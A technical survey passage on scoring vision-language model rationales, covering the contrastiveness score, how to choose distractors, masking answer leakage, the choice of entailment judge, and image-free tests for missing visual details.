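*Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) adds the rule that distractors must be visually relevant, distinct from the answer, and similar to it in length, grammatical form and specificity. This rule would have prevented some of the overlaps above. "Living room" would fail as a distractor for "room" because it is more specific. The instructions also forbid "none of the above" and "cannot be determined", which suits contrastiveness scoring because neither describes anything in the picture that a rationale could support or rule out.

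### Vetting a set

These faults are easiest to catch before anyone has seen the scores, when no one is tempted to choose alternatives that give the expected result. A short check might go as follows.

1. List the prediction and all the alternatives, and merge any that mean the same thing. If the true answer is known and missing, add it once.
2. Ask of each alternative whether it and the prediction could both be right about the same image. If so, remove it or replace it with one at the same level of detail.
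3. Name something that could be visible in the image and would decide between the alternative and the prediction. If nobody can think of anything, the alternative is no use for judging the rationale.
4. Give the question and the options to a text-only model without the image. Replace any alternative that it can confidently eliminate, unless that alternative is the true answer.
5. After scoring, keep the entailment probability of every option and recalculate the score with each alternative left out in turn. If one alternative causes most of the loss, check it again for overlap.

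For the bottle, the fourth step would remove the pen, the laser pointer and the torch. "Dried herbs" would be a poor replacement, because many people count herbs as spices. "Sesame seeds" would be better, because the label or the shape of the contents could show which answer is right.

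## Hiding the answer words before scoring

Suppose the rationale for the clock photo were "it is noon, so the answer is noon". An entailment model would give "noon" a probability near 1 and the other options a probability near 0, since any statement entails itself. The contrastiveness score would be almost perfect, although the rationale offers no evidence. Answer leakage occurs when a rationale scores well because it states the answer. Most rationales state their answer, so a score that doesn't correct for leakage may largely measure whether the rationale repeats it.

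### Sorting rationales by what they give away

The concern comes from work on text-only explanations. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much a rationale helps an observer predict a model's answer. This is the idea behind the simulatability score that He and colleagues later adapted. The observer was T5-Base, a small language model standing in for a person. During training they randomly hid either the question or the rationale, so that the observer could later work from either one or from both. The adjustment for leakage has four steps.

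1. For each case, check whether the observer predicts the answer from the question alone, and then from the question and rationale together. Count a right prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The second result minus the first is the rationale's effect, which is 1, 0 or −1.
2. Show the observer the rationale without the question. If it still predicts the answer, count the rationale as leaking.
3. Average the effects separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales.
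4. Take the mean of the two averages, giving each group equal weight whatever its size.

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other ten leave it unchanged. The ordinary average effect is 36 percentage points, but the adjusted effect, which weights the two groups equally, is (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points.

The equal weighting matters because leakage is common. By the observer's test, about 85% of human explanations leaked in a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97% leaked in a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues rightly did not treat leaking explanations as bad. If a rationale reports that the clock's hands point to three and the sun is out, an observer can guess "afternoon" without seeing the question, so the test counts the rationale as a leak even though it is excellent evidence.

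The result also depends on the observer. When three of the researchers replaced T5 as the observer on 600 cases, they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. The adjustment also works on group averages, so readers cannot use it to determine whether a particular rationale's score is due to leakage.

### Blanking every candidate answer

Masking deals with leakage one rationale at a time. He and colleagues use GPT-4o to replace every mention of every candidate answer with a blank before the entailment model reads the text. Their simulatability score blanks only the predicted answer, which is not enough for comparing answers. The rationale for "empty" also called the surface "minimalist", so if only "empty" were blanked, "minimalist" would gain support just because the rationale names it.

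The cupcake rationale uses the word "icing" six times. With BLANK in its place, the rationale reads roughly as follows: the white substance is BLANK; BLANK is a usual topping for cupcakes; the picture has three cupcakes with BLANK on top; recipes often include BLANK; so the substance is probably BLANK. The entailment probability for "icing" on this text is 0.391. The contrastiveness score is 0.996, so butter, mayonnaise and ice cream must have received less than 0.002 combined. Masking removes the word "icing" but leaves the general knowledge about cupcakes in the text.

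### When the answer is the evidence

Masking works only if the answer and the evidence for it are different words, which they aren't when the answer is itself a visible property. For example, the rationale for "pink" cited the man's pink pyjamas, which masking turns into "BLANK pyjamas". This removes the only observation that matters to a blind user who wants to know the colour.

The resulting score of 0.073 is oddly low even for a text that contains nothing about colour, which should support "pink", "blue", "red" and "green" equally and so score 0.25. The entailment probability for "pink" was 0.025, so the probabilities for the other three colours must have added up to about 0.32. Nothing in the text favours them over pink, so the gap presumably comes from the entailment model's prior associations with pyjamas.

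Hossain and colleagues found a similar case with their tool ExCritique, which uses the newer GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-4o. A model answered that a shirt was white when it was black, and the rationale scored 0.001. The low score fits the wrong answer, but masking had removed the colour words, and a rationale for the correct answer, "black", could have lost its evidence in the same way. Hossain and colleagues warn against treating such a score as definitive. Five of the 16 AI researchers and practitioners who tried the tool found cases where masking seemed to leave the entailment model little to judge.

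Questions about written text have the same problem. When a VizWiz user asked what a screen said, GPT-4o answered "set up windows" and quoted that title from the screen. Blanking the title removes what the user asked for. Counting questions are sometimes easier. If the answer is "four", blanking it removes the number from "There are four birds" but leaves "two on the wire and two on the roof", which still supports the answer.

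When an answer contains a proper name, the masking model may have to either remove evidence or leave part of the answer visible. GPT-4o said a photograph showed "downtown Toronto" and cited the logo of TD, the Toronto-Dominion Bank, on a tall building. Blanking "Toronto" everywhere would remove part of the bank's name, which is the best evidence in the rationale, but blanking only the full phrase "downtown Toronto" would leave half the answer in that name.

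### Lost arguments and surviving paraphrases

Masking can also spoil a rationale that argues against the alternatives by name. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a human explanation of why Rio de Janeiro is the answer to a question about a town known for disco. The explanation rejects the other options one by one, stating for example that "Germany is the country and not a town". Since "town" is also an option, masking produces "BLANK is the country and not a BLANK", and the entailment model can no longer identify which option the sentence excludes. The argument against New York survives masking better because it mentions Central Park and the Statue of Liberty, which identify the city without naming it.

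The human experts in He and colleagues' study accepted such arguments, so here the score can differ from the standard it is meant to approximate. Labelling the blanks "option A" and "option B" would preserve the arguments, but also the statement that option A is correct.

Masking can also remove too little, leaving paraphrases that give away the answer. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tested four increasingly strict masks on 60 explanations of chess moves. An automatic detector still found clues in 56.7% of the explanations under each of the three lighter masks, partly because those masks deliberately kept words such as "promotion". The strictest mask removed everything the detector looked for, but a description of a player's strategy could still narrow down the move.

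A stricter mask is not always better, because it can remove evidence along with restatements of the answer. With "noon" blanked, the clock rationale still contains the claim that the sun is at its highest point. That claim is false, but it describes the scene, so it should count towards "noon" until somebody checks it. "Midday" would only restate the answer. One way to tell evidence from restatement is to ask whether a person could check the phrase against the image without already answering the question. By this test "pink" is a restatement too, even though it is also the observation the user needs, so no rule about wording alone will handle colour questions well.

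*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) describes a more careful instruction for the masking model. GPT-4o must also blank equivalents of the answer, such as "four" for "4", the number with a unit attached, and paraphrases of "cannot be determined". It must leave the answer word in place where the rationale merely repeats the question, which would have preserved some uses of "town" in the disco example. However, masking equivalents also removes more descriptions that carry evidence.

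### Cheaper repairs

The simplest change is to mask only the conclusion. This is easy for the MMMU-Pro rationales, because a program can delete the last line, which gives the answer. Masking is harder when the answer appears earlier. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds answers with fixed patterns for mathematics problems and with a language model for science and law-school admission questions. It then excludes from the score any point where the preceding text reveals the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) also needs a model to judge some cases, because a text can reveal the answer by paraphrasing it.

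Masking only the conclusion would keep "pink pyjamas" and the arguments against Germany and New York. It would also keep "three cupcakes with icing on top", so a model could score highly by describing its answer as something it had seen. This method suits long chains of reasoning better than the short rationales that models write after answering, which often put the conclusion and the observation in the same sentence.

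Another option is to score each rationale twice, with and without masking. If both scores are high, the rationale's support for the answer does not depend only on the answer words. If the score drops sharply after masking, the rationale either restates the answer or reports a directly visible property, and someone has to read it to find out which. Scoring twice doubles the entailment model's computation, and the unmasked score will often be uninformative because most rationales name their answer and score well without masking. The size of the drop still helps in deciding which rationales to inspect.

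Flagging questions about colour, number or written text takes almost no effort. Instead of reporting 0.073 for the pink pyjamas, an application could report that contrastiveness does not apply. Fewer questions would then get a score, and the loss could be considerable for blind users, who often ask what a label or a screen says. A flag based on the question's wording will also miss cases such as "Is the light on?", which is about a visible property but doesn't mention colour, number or text. It is safer to flag the question first and then read the masked rationale to see whether anything relevant remains.

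### Measures designed to resist leakage

Some researchers have replaced masking with trained evaluators. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare a rationale with a "vacuous" one that merely joins the question and answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous version is that they can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One evaluator predicts the answer y from the vacuous rationale b alone, and another from b together with the real rationale r. The score is

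REV = log p(y given r and b) − log p(y given b).

A positive score means that the real rationale adds support for the answer, zero means that it adds none, and a negative score means that it supports a different answer. For 80% of the 250 GPT-3 explanations tested, the sign of the score agreed with human judgements of whether the explanation supported the answer.

REV requires two fine-tuned models and a training set of good human rationales. It also doesn't measure whether a rationale is factually correct, and it can give a high score to one that supports a wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues applied it to two older language models, GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and LaMDA 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

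Jiang and colleagues also point out that if the vacuous rationale already reveals the answer, a good rationale has nothing left to add. Their measure, RORA, uses an evaluator trained to disregard leaking words. A small model first learns to guess answers from rationales alone. Because it is too simple to follow much reasoning, the words it relies on are likely to be leaks. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, while the example's correct answer stays the same. Jiang and colleagues then train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on features that work in only some of them. The score is the log probability of the answer given the question and rationale, minus its log probability given the question alone.

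They tested the measures on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Rationale | No leakage control | Hase and colleagues' measure | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
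| The answer alone | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Without any control, adding the answer raises the score to 0.673, close to the expected maximum of 0.69 for going from a 50% chance to certainty. The measure of Hase and colleagues is undefined in two rows because every rationale leaked, leaving the non-leaking group empty. REV ranks the bare answer above the human-written facts. It did much better on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where it gave human rationales 0.284 and the bare answer −0.010. Only RORA gives the facts nearly the same score with and without the answer and ranks both well above the empty rationales.

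RORA also takes the most work of these methods, since it needs a labelled collection of rationales, four trained models and some tuning. If the penalty is too strong, the evaluator stops learning from any part of the rationale and all scores fall towards zero. Jiang and colleagues did not simply mask the suspect words because a model trained on masked text can learn to infer what is missing. For example, the form of a verb after a blank may reveal that the missing word was "not". The entailment model of He and colleagues was not trained on masked text, but grammar could still help it, since "an" before a blank fits "afternoon" and not "morning".

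Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, use the explanation to rewrite a statement about an image and then run the original model on the new statement, instead of scoring the explanation's text. If the explanation is that a dog is an animal, a model that accepts "the dog is barking at the girl" should also accept "the animal is barking at the girl". This tests whether the explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour, not whether it gives a reader evidence. The method also requires explanations with a simple logical form, and Jiang and colleagues consider most free-text rationales too complex for it.

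Neither REV nor RORA would be likely to give much credit to the rationale about the pink pyjamas. REV's vacuous rationale would already state that the pants are pink, so the real one would add almost nothing. RORA's rewriting model would probably change "pink" to "blue" or "red", and the evaluator would learn to ignore colour words. A person or a system has to check the colour in the photograph to find out whether the rationale should be believed.

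## Scoring how far the rationale supports each answer

After masking, an entailment model assesses how far the evidence left in the rationale supports each candidate answer. He et al. turn these assessments into a single number in three steps.

1. Combine the question with each candidate answer to make a statement. In the prompt's example, "What is the man waiting for?" and "taxi" become "The man is waiting for taxi." GPT-4o does this for the prediction and every alternative.
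2. Give the entailment model the masked rationale as its premise and one statement at a time as its hypothesis, to get an entailment probability for each.
3. Divide the prediction's probability by the sum of the probabilities of all the candidates, including the prediction.

If p₀ is the entailment probability of the prediction and p₁ to pₖ are those of the k alternatives, then

contrastiveness = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁ + … + pₖ).

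In the cow-and-sheep question from Hossain and colleagues, the rationale's support was 0.915 for the predicted answer, "symbiotic", and 0.995 for the correct answer, "competitive". The other options added almost nothing to the total, so the prediction's score is 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479.

The rationale therefore supports the true alternative slightly more than the answer it was written to defend. A reader who sees only the score of 0.479 can tell that the prediction has about half of the total support, but not that a single rival has the other half, or which rival it is.

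### The entailment model

The entailment model comes from *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Older entailment models were trained mostly on single-sentence premises, but a rationale usually has several sentences and leaves some steps unstated. Sanyal and colleagues collected ten datasets, most of them with longer premises, and reduced the task to deciding whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Where a dataset had separate labels for a premise that contradicts the hypothesis and one that neither supports nor contradicts it, they merged the two into "not support".

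Because of this merger, a low probability for "afternoon" can mean either that the rationale rules it out or that the rationale has no bearing on it. The contrastiveness score counts both cases as success.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-xxl, an open language model. The prompt contains the premise and the hypothesis and asks whether the hypothesis is correct, given the premise. The entailment probability s compares the model's probabilities for the next word:

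s = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

Values above 0.5 count as support. For training, they paired each supported hypothesis h with a weaker one, h′, for the same premise. The weaker hypotheses were wrong options from question-answering datasets and contradictions written by GPT-3.5. Training penalises the model unless h scores higher than h′ by at least a margin m:

loss = max(0, s(h′) − s(h) + m).

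(The paper prints the two scores the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would reward the wrong order.) Ranking suits multiple-choice questions because a wrong option is often just less plausible than the right one. In one of the paper's examples, a camper has heard a very scary ghost story. The correct option is that she will want to run screaming, but she might also want to cry.

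The benchmark results are reported as macro-F1, the average of a model's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on "support" and "not support". Over the ten datasets, the ranked model averaged 0.78, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.71 for Flan-T5-xxl without the extra training. On the seven datasets not used in its training, the ranked model averaged 0.82, and a version trained on ordinary yes-or-no labels averaged 0.79.

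ECQA, a set of human-written explanations for the right answers to commonsense questions, is the part of the benchmark most like the rationales that He and colleagues score. The model's macro-F1 on ECQA was only 0.48, but this means it accepted about 92% of the explanations. Every ECQA case has the label "support", so a single "no" makes a model's F1 on "not support" zero and limits its macro-F1 to 0.5. A macro-F1 of 0.48 therefore means an F1 of about 0.96 on "support", which corresponds to 92% acceptance because no "yes" can be wrong here. GPT-4 also scored 0.48, and so did people on a sample of 100 cases.

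ECQA, as used here, contains no explanations paired with wrong answers, so it doesn't test whether the model would give a rival answer a low support score, as the contrastiveness score requires.

A further experiment gives some indirect evidence that it can. Sanyal and colleagues took 40 rationales per question from each of four older language models, used the entailment model to pick the five that best supported their own answers, and took a vote among those five answers. For UL2, the weakest model, average accuracy on three multiple-choice sets was 67.0%, compared with 58.6% with all 40 answers counted. For ChatGPT it was 89.0%, compared with 87.3%. Answers with better support from their rationales were evidently more often right. All of these questions were text-only, though.

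### Would a newer judge do better?

Hossain and colleagues used a newer model for the other steps but kept this entailment model, although GPT-4, which it rivalled, is now several generations old. Nobody seems to have compared entailment models on the contrastiveness score itself, and the evidence from related tasks is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that small specialised models are too weak to score support. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that fact-checks peer reviews by splitting each comment into premises and verifying them one by one. Replacing its verifier with MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to test whether a document supports a claim, lowered the system's AUROC from 63.0 to 54.0, where 50 is chance. But *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) reports the same observed agreement for a small pretrained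 entailment model as for a multimodal language model, and its final system uses the small model because it is cheaper.

A larger model may also be a more lenient judge. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave verifiers a hypothesis and the evidence needed to establish it, sometimes with pieces missing, in which case the right verdict was "not entailed". On a set of science facts, the larger of two conventional entailment models got 83.5% of these incomplete cases right, compared with 67.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.4% for GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models tend to fill the gaps from their own knowledge. The conventional models were instead too strict. With all the evidence present, the larger one accepted only 76.8% of the science hypotheses, compared with 97.4% for GPT-4o.

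Filling gaps in the rationale is the worse fault when judging contrast, because the score is supposed to expose missing details. The model of Sanyal and colleagues may share this fault, since they define the task as drawing inferences from both the text and the model's internal knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tries to correct it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to base its verdicts on the evidence supplied. The small verifier in *ThinknCheck* (2026) writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so a reader could at least see where it relied on something the rationale didn't mention.

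A plausible explanation can make a judge that also sees the image less likely to reject a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such judges on questions about medical images, charts and pictures prone to hallucination. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible one. The effect varied a lot between judges. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7%. The judges also accepted more right answers when given explanations, so Cai and colleagues found a general shift towards acceptance and no clear change in the ability to tell right from wrong.

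A more basic objection to such a judge is that if it sees the clock, it can work out the time, so its probability for "afternoon" no longer measures how far the rationale supports that answer. A text-only model is in the same position as a user who cannot see the picture.

Until someone runs a direct comparison, using two judges is the practical choice. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) did this with GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 8B, which agreed on whether responses supported claims with a weighted kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For contrastiveness, the cases to inspect would be those where the two models disagree about which option the rationale best supports. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models fill the same gaps in the rationale.

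### What a score of 0.5 means

One participant in the ExCritique study asked for examples of what a score of 0.5 or near zero means. Neither score has a single meaning. The points below follow from the formula, but how often they matter in real data is untested.

The score is p₀ / (p₀ + R), where R is the combined entailment probability of all the alternatives, so a score of 0.5 means only that p₀ = R. A rationale that supports all n options equally scores 1/n, which is 0.25 for a four-option A-OKVQA question and 0.10 for a ten-option MMMU-Pro question. A score of 0.5 is therefore twice this no-discrimination value in A-OKVQA and five times it in MMMU-Pro, but equal to it when there are only two options. This means that a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 tests for a different degree of discrimination depending on the number of options in the dataset's questions.

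The sum also hides how the support is distributed. Suppose a question has ten options and the prediction has an entailment probability of 0.9. If one rival also has 0.9 and the other eight have 0, the score is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. The score is the same if all nine rivals have 0.1. In the first case, the rationale fails to separate two answers. In the second, it favours the prediction nine to one over each rival, and most readers would call it a good rationale.

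A score above 0.5 still means the prediction has more support than all its rivals combined, and so more than any one of them. A score below 1/n means the prediction has less than the average support, so at least one rival must have more. Between those two values, the score doesn't show whether the rationale supports the prediction best. If there were four options, the cow-and-sheep score falls in this range.

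Because the score depends only on ratios, it also doesn't measure how strongly the rationale supports the prediction. A prediction at 0.02 against a single rival at 0.0001 scores 0.02 / 0.0201, or about 0.995. A prediction at 0.9 against a rival at 0.0045 gets the same score, even though the entailment model's output indicates strong support for it and almost none for the first prediction.

Scores based on such low values are also sensitive to changes in the rival's probability that are negligible for most purposes. If the rival's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the score for the prediction at 0.02 drops from 0.995 to 0.667, while the score for a prediction at 0.9 drops only from 0.9999 to 0.989. The score for the pink pyjamas is a real example, since it rests on a probability of only 0.025 for "pink".

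The training of the entailment model adds to the problem, because its ranking loss depends on the difference between two probabilities, while the contrastiveness score depends on their ratio. With a margin of 0.3, the ranking loss is zero for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and also for 0.9 and 0.01. With two options, the first pair gives a contrastiveness score of 0.60 and the second gives 0.99, but the ranking loss does not train the model to produce one score rather than the other.

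### Why the score is not a posterior probability

The score is not the probability that the prediction is right, even though the candidates' shares add up to 1. It may still correlate with accuracy, but the formula gives no reason to expect this, so it would have to be tested.

Calculating a posterior probability with Bayes' rule requires a prior probability for each answer and the probability of the evidence if that answer were true. The entailment model estimates neither, and its input doesn't specify that exactly one statement is correct. Coherent probabilities for mutually exclusive answers cannot add up to more than 1, but the model's outputs add up to 1.91 for the cow and sheep and 1.71 for the clock photo.

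Dividing by the total is one way to make the numbers add up to 1, but other ways would give quite different results. If we treat the entailment probabilities as independent judgements and condition on exactly one answer being true, each answer's share is proportional to p / (1 − p) instead of p. "Noon" would then get 0.95 for the clock photo, compared with a contrastiveness score of 0.57, and "Symbiotic" would get 0.05, compared with 0.479.

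The second result shows the rationale's preference for "competitive" much more clearly. But this formula is too sensitive near 1 to recommend. Lowering the probability of "competitive" from 0.995 to 0.99 would almost double the share of "symbiotic", to 0.10. Still, comparing the two results shows how much the score depends on the formula.

The individual probabilities are also poorly calibrated. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, note that probabilities taken directly from a language model's outputs are known to be miscalibrated, and that a model asked to state a probability tends to give round values such as 10% or 75%. They train models to estimate how likely a statement is, given a text, using human estimates, estimates from several language models, and pairs of statements in which one should be more likely than the other. The trained model spreads its prediction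 over a series of intervals between 0 and 1, and averaging over these gives a finer estimate. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier fine-tuned and prompted models on several tasks. Their model is a natural candidate to replace the entailment model, though it would still judge one statement at a time.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would estimate only what follows if the rationale is true. In another example from Hossain and colleagues, the question was which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles. Solution A had more particles in the same volume, but the VQA model answered that the concentrations were equal. Its rationale still got a contrastiveness score of 1.00 because it consistently supported that wrong answer and no other.

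### General knowledge in the icing example

The rationale for "icing" scores 0.996, although the entailment probability of "icing" is only 0.391. That is below the 0.5 threshold of Sanyal and colleagues, so by their standard the rationale does not support "icing". The score is almost perfect only because the other answers have even lower entailment probabilities.

Nothing in the masked text explains why they scored so badly. Butter is an ingredient in most cupcake recipes too, and the text mentions no texture, shape or sheen that would distinguish icing from butter or ice cream. The difference in scores most likely comes from the statements themselves. "The white substance on top of the cupcakes is mayo" is implausible even without the rationale, because the question already mentions the cupcakes and the colour.

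The entailment model's output is reasonable here, since the white substance on a cupcake is usually icing. But the rationale gets credit for ruling out alternatives that general knowledge had already ruled out.

### What to report beside the score

The calculation already produces two of the missing facts, which are the entailment probability of the prediction and the name and probability of the strongest rival answer. The table adds them to four of the examples. Some of the rival probabilities are bounds calculated from the published scores.

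| Subject of the question | Contrastiveness | Prediction and its support | Strongest rival and its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.57 | noon, 0.98 | afternoon, 0.72 |
| Cow and sheep | 0.48 | symbiotic, 0.915 | competitive, 0.995 |
| Cupcakes | 1.00 | icing, 0.391 | unknown, below 0.002 |
| Pants | 0.07 | pink, 0.025 | unknown, at least 0.10 |

With these columns, the first two rows no longer look alike. The clock rationale favours its own answer but leaves a strong rival answer, and the other rationale favours the rival. The last two rows have scores at opposite ends of the scale, but in both, the rationale supports its answer too weakly to count as entailment.

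One condition in the user study by He and colleagues used a version of this idea, listing the alternatives with an entailment probability of at least 0.5. A fixed threshold can miss the strongest rival when every answer has a low probability. If the prediction had 0.39 and a rival 0.30, the list would be empty, even though the rationale barely separates the two answers. Always naming the strongest rival is safer.

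A third figure requires a second rationale, which the same VLM writes for the same answer without seeing the image. The evaluator masks this rationale in the same way and scores it against the same options. If the image-free rationale for "icing" also scores about 0.99, the image contributed little or nothing to the original score. If it scores much lower, the original rationale contains something that the question and general knowledge did not supply. No study has tested this comparison as a supplement to contrastiveness, so the proposal is an inference from the formula and the icing example.

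Related work suggests that the comparison would often be informative. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46.1% of the questions in ten domains, at least one of five commercial models could answer correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image to detect answers that only appear to depend on the image. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) measures a model's preference between two answers, first from the question alone and then with a text, an image or both added.

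The last of these designs also suggests a baseline that takes less computation, because the VLM doesn't have to generate a second rationale. The entailment model instead scores the options against a neutral premise, such as "There are three cupcakes in the picture". The scores show how far the statements' own plausibility separates them.

An image-free rationale may include invented visual details. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models without an image often describe one anyway, choosing details that would imply their answer, and that these descriptions are not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. Without the clock photo, a VLM defending "noon" might write that the hands point to twelve and so score higher than it did with the photo. The instructions should therefore state that there is no image and ask for general reasons only. If the model still invents details, a high image-free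 score no longer measures general knowledge, but it is a useful warning that invented details can score as high as observed ones.

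## Other tests for a missing visual detail

The contrastiveness score needs plausible alternatives, and it often fails on questions about colour or written text. Other tests, most built for a different purpose, can also show that a text omits something important. Some researchers give the text to a model that cannot see the image. Others compare the text with a list of relevant details, or change the image and ask the question again.

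### Answering without the image

A description that contains every relevant detail of a picture should let someone who cannot see the picture answer the question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, built a training method for VLMs on this idea. The VLM receives an image and a question and writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. Next, the same VLM receives only the question and its own description, and answers again. If c is the description, q the question and f(c, q) the second answer, the visual reward is

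r = 1 if f(c, q) is correct, and r = 0 otherwise.

A correct first answer earns a separate reward, and both rewards include a small bonus for following the required format.

If we tested the clock photo's rationale this way, a model given only the text about the sun at its highest point would almost certainly answer "noon". The right answer is "afternoon", so the reward would be 0, and we would know that the text was incomplete or contained an error. Without the right answer, we could check only whether the text-only model's answer matches the prediction. The clock rationale would pass that check, just as it scored 0.98 on simulatability.

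Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 47,000 questions, with and without the visual reward, and compared their accuracy on seven benchmarks. The reward raised the average from 47.6% to 48.8% for the 3B model and from 50.3% to 52.2% for the 7B model. For the 7B model, about 60% of the total gain came from one benchmark, a test of visual number sense, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 42.8% to 40.7%. Better descriptions may not explain all of the gain, because the second pass also gives the model practice in reasoning from text, as Li and colleagues note.

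A more direct measure is their language shortcut rate, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash cannot recover the answer from the model's description. In the paper, the average rate falls with the visual reward from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. But the seven benchmark results printed beside these figures average 9.1% without the reward and 8.4% with it for the 3B model, and 8.7% in both conditions for the 7B model. So there is little sign that the larger model's descriptions became more complete. The measure's name is also too specific, because a model may have detected the deciding detail but left it out of its description.

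The visual reward has no protection against answer leakage. The prompts don't mask anything, and they ask for a description detailed enough to lead to the correct answer, so a description that states the answer can earn the full reward. Any description can also earn it if the model can guess the answer from general knowledge. Training limits the harm from guessing by comparing each response's reward with its group's average, so when every description for a question earns the reward, none gains an advantage. This comparison doesn't prevent leakage, because a description that states the right answer will score higher than one that doesn't.

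### Descriptions written without the question

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) guards against both problems more carefully. It measures how well a caption can replace its image, using 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images include everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes a robot might encounter. A VLM describes each image without seeing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, then answers them from the description.

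A VLM that captions an image without seeing the question cannot tailor the caption to include the answer. If the caption mentions a black shirt and a later question asks about the shirt's colour, "black" is a useful detail that doesn't need masking.

To deal with guessing, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen each question and its options ten times without the image or caption, and dropped the questions it answered correctly more often than chance would explain. They also added the option "Cannot answer from the caption" to every question except those with yes-or-no answers. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and this extra option 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four options, the extra option scores 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 a blind guess would earn on average. When Qwen had no caption, it chose the extra option 92.6% of the time, so it still guessed occasionally.

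The filter tested Qwen without captions, so it cannot detect guesses based on the gist of a caption. For example, a model that reads "a kitchen" may infer a sink that the caption never mentions. Questions that can be answered this way may have passed the filter.

GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, but its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when it used its own captions. The 98% is inflated because GPT-5 had helped to write and check the questions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, lost 32.4 points. It trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.1 points with the images and by 17.2 points with captions. A model can evidently see a detail well enough to answer a question about it and still leave it out of a description. The losses were smallest for shopping pages (5.0 points for GPT-5) and largest for robot scenes (13.8 points).

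Captions averaging about 317 words scored 33.8 points higher than captions averaging about 21 words, but a further increase to 471 words added only 0.35 points. These results do not apply directly to rationales, which have to support one answer to one known question and can do so in a sentence. Anyone testing a rationale can still take the same two precautions against guessing, by first checking whether the text-only model answers correctly from the question alone and by allowing it to reply that the text is insufficient.

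### Letting the text-only model ask

A wrong answer from a text-only model is a sign that something may be missing, but it gives no clue about what. In the training method of Gkountouras and Titov (2025), in *Clarification as Supervision*, the text-only model can ask. A small VLM sees an image and a question, usually a mathematical one, and writes a description. A text-only reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, then either answers or requests a specific detail, which a frozen copy of the VLM supplies. The VLM being trained receives a reward of

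- 1 if the reasoning model answers correctly without asking
- 0.7 if it answers correctly after asking
- 0 if it answers incorrectly.

Only the first description affects the training, so the VLM learns to include the details that the reasoning model would otherwise have to request. For the clock photo, the obvious request would be "What time does the clock show?", which identifies exactly which detail is missing.

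Gkountouras and Titov tested the trained VLMs on seven benchmarks without letting the reasoning model request clarification. The reasoning model's average accuracy was 39.0% with descriptions from an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 40.3% after the VLM was trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward, and 43.4% after training with the three-level reward. When they allowed requests again to measure how often they occurred, the reasoning model made fewer with the three-level reward than with the simple one. The rate was 29% compared with 41% on MathVision, a set of competition problems, and 30% compared with 50% on MathVerse, which consists of problems with diagrams.

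It is less clear that the requests identify details whose absence causes wrong answers. Without a reply, the reasoning model's accuracy was 22.5% on the MathVision questions where it had asked for something, compared with 36.7% on all MathVision questions without clarification. Gkountouras and Titov report that denying the request reduced accuracy by the difference, 14.2 percentage points, but the two accuracies come from different sets of questions. The other three figures in the same comparison have the same problem. These figures show that the model tends to ask about questions it does badly on, which may simply be the hard ones.

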